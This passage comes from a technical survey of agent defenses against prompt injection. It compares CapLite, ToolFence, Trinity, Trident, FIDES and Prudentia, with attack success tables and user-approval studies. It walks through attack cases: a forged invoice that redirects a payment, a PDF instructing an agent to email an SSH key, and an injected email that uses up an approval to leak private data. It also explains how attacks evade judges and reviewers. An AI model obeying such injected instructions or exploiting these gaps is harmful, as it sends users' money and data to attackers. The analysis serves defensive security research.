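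Dates, times and the choice of what to read are also exposed. Xu and colleagues had a model label all 79 arguments of the write tools, and CapLite's rules placed 17 of them in a less protected group than the model did. Most of these were dates and times, but one set the permission on a shared file.

The value check also doesn't test what role a value had in the request. If a user asks the agent to send Bob the notes from a meeting with Carol, both names are in G(q), so a model that confuses them could send the notes to Carol and still pass the check. The attacker gains little from this unless the user has mentioned someone the attacker controls.

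### ToolFence: permissions that name a source

Many ordinary requests, such as paying the bill in a named file, fail CapLite's rule because the user doesn't state the values. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) allows such requests by again relying on a model-written artifact, but one that grants much narrower permissions. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, a model turns the request into capabilities. Each capability names a tool, limits how many times the agent may use it, and sets a rule for each sensitive argument. The argument's value must either appear in the request or come from a specified field of a named tool's output in the current session.

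Suppose the user asks for a payment of $100 to BillPay. The capability allows one call to `send_money` with exactly that recipient and amount. A payment to Mallory fails because the recipient doesn't match, and a second payment to BillPay fails because no uses remain. Both checks run in code. Tool results can supply values where a rule allows it, but they can't create capabilities.

If the agent needs to make a call that no capability covers, an isolated model reviews it. The model receives the user's request and the form of the proposed capability, without the values. ToolFence saves the forms of approved capabilities for reuse in later sessions. For example, after approving a payment whose recipient and amount both come from the user's request, it can allow a later payment to someone else without a new review, provided that recipient and amount also come from the user's request. The saved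 form holds no account number, so a recipient from one session can't carry over into another. However, an overly broad form could carry over, and it would not be reviewed again.

ToolFence also faced attacks outside AgentDojo. These are the attack success rates with Alibaba's Qwen3-max:

| Benchmark | Where the attack is | No defense | IPIGuard | CaMeL | ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Tool results | 21.2% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
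| Agent Security Bench | Tool results and memory | 40.2% | 17.2% | 10.4% | 4.2% |
| MCPTox | Tool descriptions | 38.1% | 15.1% | 12.3% | 6.1% |
| AgentLAB | Many records across a long task | 76.3% | 45.4% | 35.2% | 29.4% |

On AgentDojo, ToolFence lowered utility by only 2 points, to 64.3 percent, while CaMeL completed 43.1 percent of tasks. On AgentLAB, attacks on ToolFence succeeded 20.1 to 38.3 percent of the time, depending on the model. These attacks spread their instructions over several emails, calendar entries and files, so the harmful action looks like a necessary part of the task. In the ToolFence paper, Li and colleagues report that the judge sometimes responds by granting overly broad permissions. The attacker's text never reaches the judge directly, but it influences what the agent proposes.

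In tests on Llama3.3-70B, removing the rules on arguments raised attack success on Agent Security Bench from 5.1 to 24.0 percent. Removing the judge barely changed attack success but lowered utility under attack from 44.3 to 35.8 percent, because the first set of capabilities had left out legitimate steps. Without the saved approvals, the judge ran twice as often and security stayed the same.

In a separate test of its permissions, ToolFence accepted 5 of 285 unauthorized calls, all from one AgentDojo task in which the user's request identified the attacker's account as a new landlord's. CapLite's check on values would also accept the account, since its number is in the request, and neither defense can detect whether the user has been deceived.

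### Trinity: a planner that reads everything and has no privileges

The designs above all keep some planner or compiler away from untrusted content. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, instead propose Trinity, an architecture in which the planner reads the emails, documents and web pages. They assume that an attacker may control the planner completely. The planner can only propose actions from a fixed vocabulary. A separate worker carries them out, and it receives labeled extracts instead of the original documents.

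Between the two is a monitor called the command gate, which applies a function σ:

σ(action, parameters, context) → allow or deny

The context includes who the user is, how sensitive the data is and whether it came from a trusted source. In one example, an attacker hides an instruction in a PDF for the agent to email them the user's SSH key. The planner may propose this email, but the gate denies it because the policy forbids sending confidential data without an explicit step to declassify it.

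The plan never granted any permissions, so poisoning it gives the attacker no new ones. However, σ applies a standing policy written by people, and the context that Bhattarai and Vu describe doesn't include the user's request. The agent could therefore have the same permissions whether the user asks it to summarize a document or pay a supplier. PlanGuard or CapLite would block a payment during the summary task because the user hadn't asked for one.

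As with FORGE, the only guarantee is that the gate never runs an action its policy denies, and Bhattarai and Vu say explicitly that this does not ensure good outcomes. The paper has no experiments but proposes targets, including no forbidden actions on injection benchmarks, false alarms on fewer than 5 percent of ordinary tasks, and a utility loss below 10 percent.

In the Acme example, Trinity's planner would read the forged notice and propose paying 9082. If the policy lets this user pay suppliers but doesn't list their accounts, the gate would allow the transfer.

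## User approval of plans and actions

Several defenses described so far leave difficult decisions to the user. CapLite prompts the user to confirm an account number that the user's request didn't state, and Progent, FIDES and Trident can prompt the user for permission to go beyond their current rules. The user may know things that no policy contains, such as whether Acme has really changed banks. But approval helps only if the prompt shows what the attacker changed and the user notices it.

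### What a user can see in a plan

A user who reads a plan carefully can catch a step that doesn't belong, such as emailing bank statements to a stranger during an invoice payment. A changed value is harder to catch. If the agent summarizes the poisoned Acme plan as "read the invoice, pay Acme, email a confirmation", the user can't distinguish it from the clean plan, which differs only in the account number. Showing the full plan doesn't help if it leaves the account blank until the agent has read the invoice, because the user approves the payment before knowing where the money will go. Even if the plan shows account 9082, the user can't tell that the number came from a stranger's email unless the software recorded its source.

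Coding agents' plans have the same problem. In *Waypoint*, one practitioner describes a plan that could never have worked because it overlooked a network restriction recorded deep in another team's wiki. *Waypoint* also presents a tool that has the agent list its assumptions, mark which ones rest on evidence, and name the sources it could not reach. For the Acme plan, this might reveal that the account number came from an email. But the agent writes these notes itself, so text that misled it about the account could also affect how it describes the evidence.

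*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) measured how well people judge plans. Its 248 participants used a simulated assistant for six everyday tasks, such as making payments and booking flights. Three of the plans contained ordinary mistakes. Among participants who could not edit the plans, only 3 to 21 percent correctly distrusted the faulty ones, depending on the task and group. Letting people edit the plans didn't reliably help, and it made the three correct plans slightly worse on average.

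The agent could also make mistakes while carrying out a correct, approved plan. In one task, it tended to choose the wrong itinerary. Participants who left execution to the agent got the correct result 6 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for those who could intervene at each step.

### Approving a plan, a tool or one exact call

| What the user approves | Example | What an attacker can still affect |
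|---|---|---|
| A whole plan | Read the invoice, pay the account it lists, email a confirmation | Any value the plan leaves open |
| A tool | Make one payment | The recipient and the amount |
| One exact call | Pay $1,200 to account 9082 | Nothing in the call, but its values may already be false |

When users approve a plan, they are interrupted once and can see how the steps fit together. They can instead approve each exact call later, when all the values are known, but they then see each call in isolation and may have to approve many of them. Even a complete call may not show its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, a routine-looking command that runs whatever code the script contains.

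Each approval request in Trident is for one exact call. It shows every argument, labeled as trusted or untrusted, and approval allows that call to run once. If the caterer in the earlier example asks for a small extra fee for damage, the user can approve a second payment to the caterer's account on file. The root policy forbids payments to the attacker's account, so the user can't approve one even by mistake.

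### How an injection can use up an approval

Dongol compares tool approval and call approval using two versions of one agent. At each turn, the agent reads an email, Alice approves a reply, and the agent sends it. The agent's memory also holds private data. Sending that data is never part of the plan, but an attacker's email instructs the model to send it.

In the first version, *Tool Approval*, each approval permits one use of the sending tool, whatever the message contains:

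1. The agent reads the attacker's email.
2. Alice approves her reply, which permits one message.
3. Before the plan sends the reply, the model obeys the email and tries to send the private data.
4. The monitor allows the call because Alice has approved one use of the tool, and the attacker receives the data.
5. The plan tries to send Alice's reply. The approval has been used up, so the monitor denies the call.

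Alice approved a harmless reply but never saw the message that the agent sent. The reference agent, whose model never follows instructions in untrusted content, would not have sent the data, so *Tool Approval* is not relatively secure.

In the second version, *Call Approval*, Alice approves the exact contents of her reply. The injected call now gets through only if the private data happens to be identical to that reply.

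| Private data | Injected call | Planned call | What the attacker receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differs from the reply | Denied | Allowed | Alice's reply, at the planned step |
| Equals the reply | Allowed | Denied | Alice's reply, one step early |

The attacker receives the same message in both cases, so the agent is relatively secure against an attacker who sees only the contents and order of messages. An attacker who can also see when the message arrives learns whether the private data equals the reply. The reference agent does not leak this because it always sends the reply at the planned step.

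The timing leak is much less serious than the one in *Tool Approval*. It reveals one yes-or-no answer per approved reply, and to test a guess at a secret, an attacker would have to get Alice to approve a reply consisting of exactly that guess.

### Approval requests in Trident and FIDES

*Trident* reports attack success for two hypothetical users. One grants every request, and the other rejects every request that shows the attacker's call, for instance by naming the attacker's account. A real user would fall somewhere between the two.

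On ReplanInject, where the agent has to read the content that carries the attack, Trident made 0.91 to 1.25 approval requests per attacked run, depending on the model. Only 5.7 to 8.8 percent of these requests showed the attacker's call, and most of the others were for actions the user's task needed. When the user granted every request, 3.4 to 4.8 percent of attacks succeeded, but no attacks succeeded when the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's call.

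The zero assumes a perfect reviewer, but the attacker's call often looks like one more part of the task. For a user who misses the attacker's call one time in ten, *Trident* estimates that at most 0.6 percent of attacks would succeed. The one-in-ten rate is an assumption, since no real users reviewed the requests.

Even a perfect reviewer could not have stopped every attack on Progent. Between 5.8 and 11.9 percent of attacks succeeded without the attacker's call appearing in any approval request, because a policy update can permit many calls without showing the one the attacker wants.

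FIDES with approvals is a closer comparison, because it also had no successful attacks on ReplanInject under the perfect reviewer.

| Result on attacked ReplanInject runs | Trident, GPT-4.1 | FIDES, GPT-4.1 | Trident, Sonnet 4.5 | FIDES, Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per run | 0.91 | 1.19 | 1.18 | 1.46 |
| Tasks completed, any number of approvals | 54.2% | 36.6% | 64.4% | 75.2% |
| Tasks completed, at most one approval | 48.1% | 31.1% | 57.3% | 54.7% |

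With Sonnet 4.5, FIDES completed more tasks than Trident, but only when it could request approval more than once. Its advantage came from the 18 tasks where the content determines the actions, and it made about two requests per run on those tasks. On the other 27 tasks, FIDES completed 88.6 percent and Trident 89.5 percent. A wrong approval can do more damage in FIDES, because an approved call runs even though it fails the policy, while a call approved in Trident must still satisfy the root policy.

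### How carefully people review requests

There is little measured evidence, but it suggests that real users miss far more than one dangerous request in ten. In the largest experiment, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it only 13.6 percent of the time. The rejection rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. If Trident's users were this inattentive, its attack success rate would be close to the rate when users grant every request.

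The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic also had a stake in the result, since it used the study to justify replacing most of these prompts with a model reviewer. The reviewer blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Its earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave the figure as 93 percent. Most prompts are probably for harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39 percent of plans, which suggests that they examine plans more closely, although they may just prefer another approach. But of the ten practitioners interviewed for *Waypoint*, six described skimming plans, limiting their reading time or passing quickly through the review, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand.

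In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's requests. The 34 participants who had to review every action approved 40.3 percent of the unrequested ones. Approval was highest, at 88.2 percent, for calling the airport to confirm a flight and lowest, at 20.6 percent, for announcing publicly that the user was traveling. Some approvals were probably deliberate, since a user might welcome the call to the airport.

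Another group in Yan's study first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Each rule could allow the action, forbid it or have the agent ask each time. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved 66.8 percent of the unrequested actions that the agent asked about. Yan recruited some of this group later, so the comparison between groups is not fully randomized.

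In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Of these, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skim them, and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 76.6 percent said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

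People may not realize they have missed an error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a controlled study of 36 people supervising a coding agent, participants were often highly confident while overlooking errors that caused no visible failure. Other people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that problems with user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of 290 reports, and in 80 of those 105, the agent's actions were approved automatically.

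None of these studies tested whether people can spot a poisoned plan. A plausible but false account number is probably harder to notice than the clearly dangerous commands that most of Anthropic's testers approved.

### Asking less often

If attention declines as prompts accumulate, a defense can help by asking less often. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a Microsoft study, propose measuring autonomy, meaning how much an agent can do without approval while still following its security policy. For a run τ, let v(τ) be the number of calls that do not comply with the policy and therefore need approval. They define two measures:

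- Human-in-the-loop load is the total of v(τ) over all successfully completed tasks.
- TCR@k is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with v(τ) ≤ k. TCR@0 is therefore the share it completes with no approvals.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier studies overstated how much defenses reduce the number of tasks an agent can finish. Those studies counted only the tasks that a defended agent could finish without user approval, but let the undefended agent used for comparison take any action, as though a user had approved every one.

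The Prudentia agent adds three features to FIDES. Its planner receives each tool's policy and the labels on its data, must justify opening a hidden variable, and can ask the user to endorse the variable's contents as trusted. The table gives results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini. The basic agent needs user approval for every consequential action, and the others need it only for calls that fail the policy.

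| Agent | Approvals needed across completed tasks | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES needed 36.8, while their overall completion rates were similar (73.2 and 75.7 percent). Prudentia needed no approvals on WASP, a benchmark for web agents, and blocked every attack there. But users in WASP only ask the agent to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never has to read untrusted text to decide what to do.

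These measures count the decisions a user has to make but don't assess their quality. Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals in runs without attacks and assumed that a user would stop any consequential call caused by an injection. They acknowledge that frequent prompts can lead people to approve without thinking.

Endorsement reduces the number of prompts, but each one can authorize more actions. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. The planner then treats the email as trusted, and actions based on it no longer need approval. If the user endorsed the forged Acme notice, the planner could write account 9082 into the payment, and the policy would allow the transfer without another prompt. To prevent this, the user would have to recognize the forgery before seeing the payment the agent planned to make.
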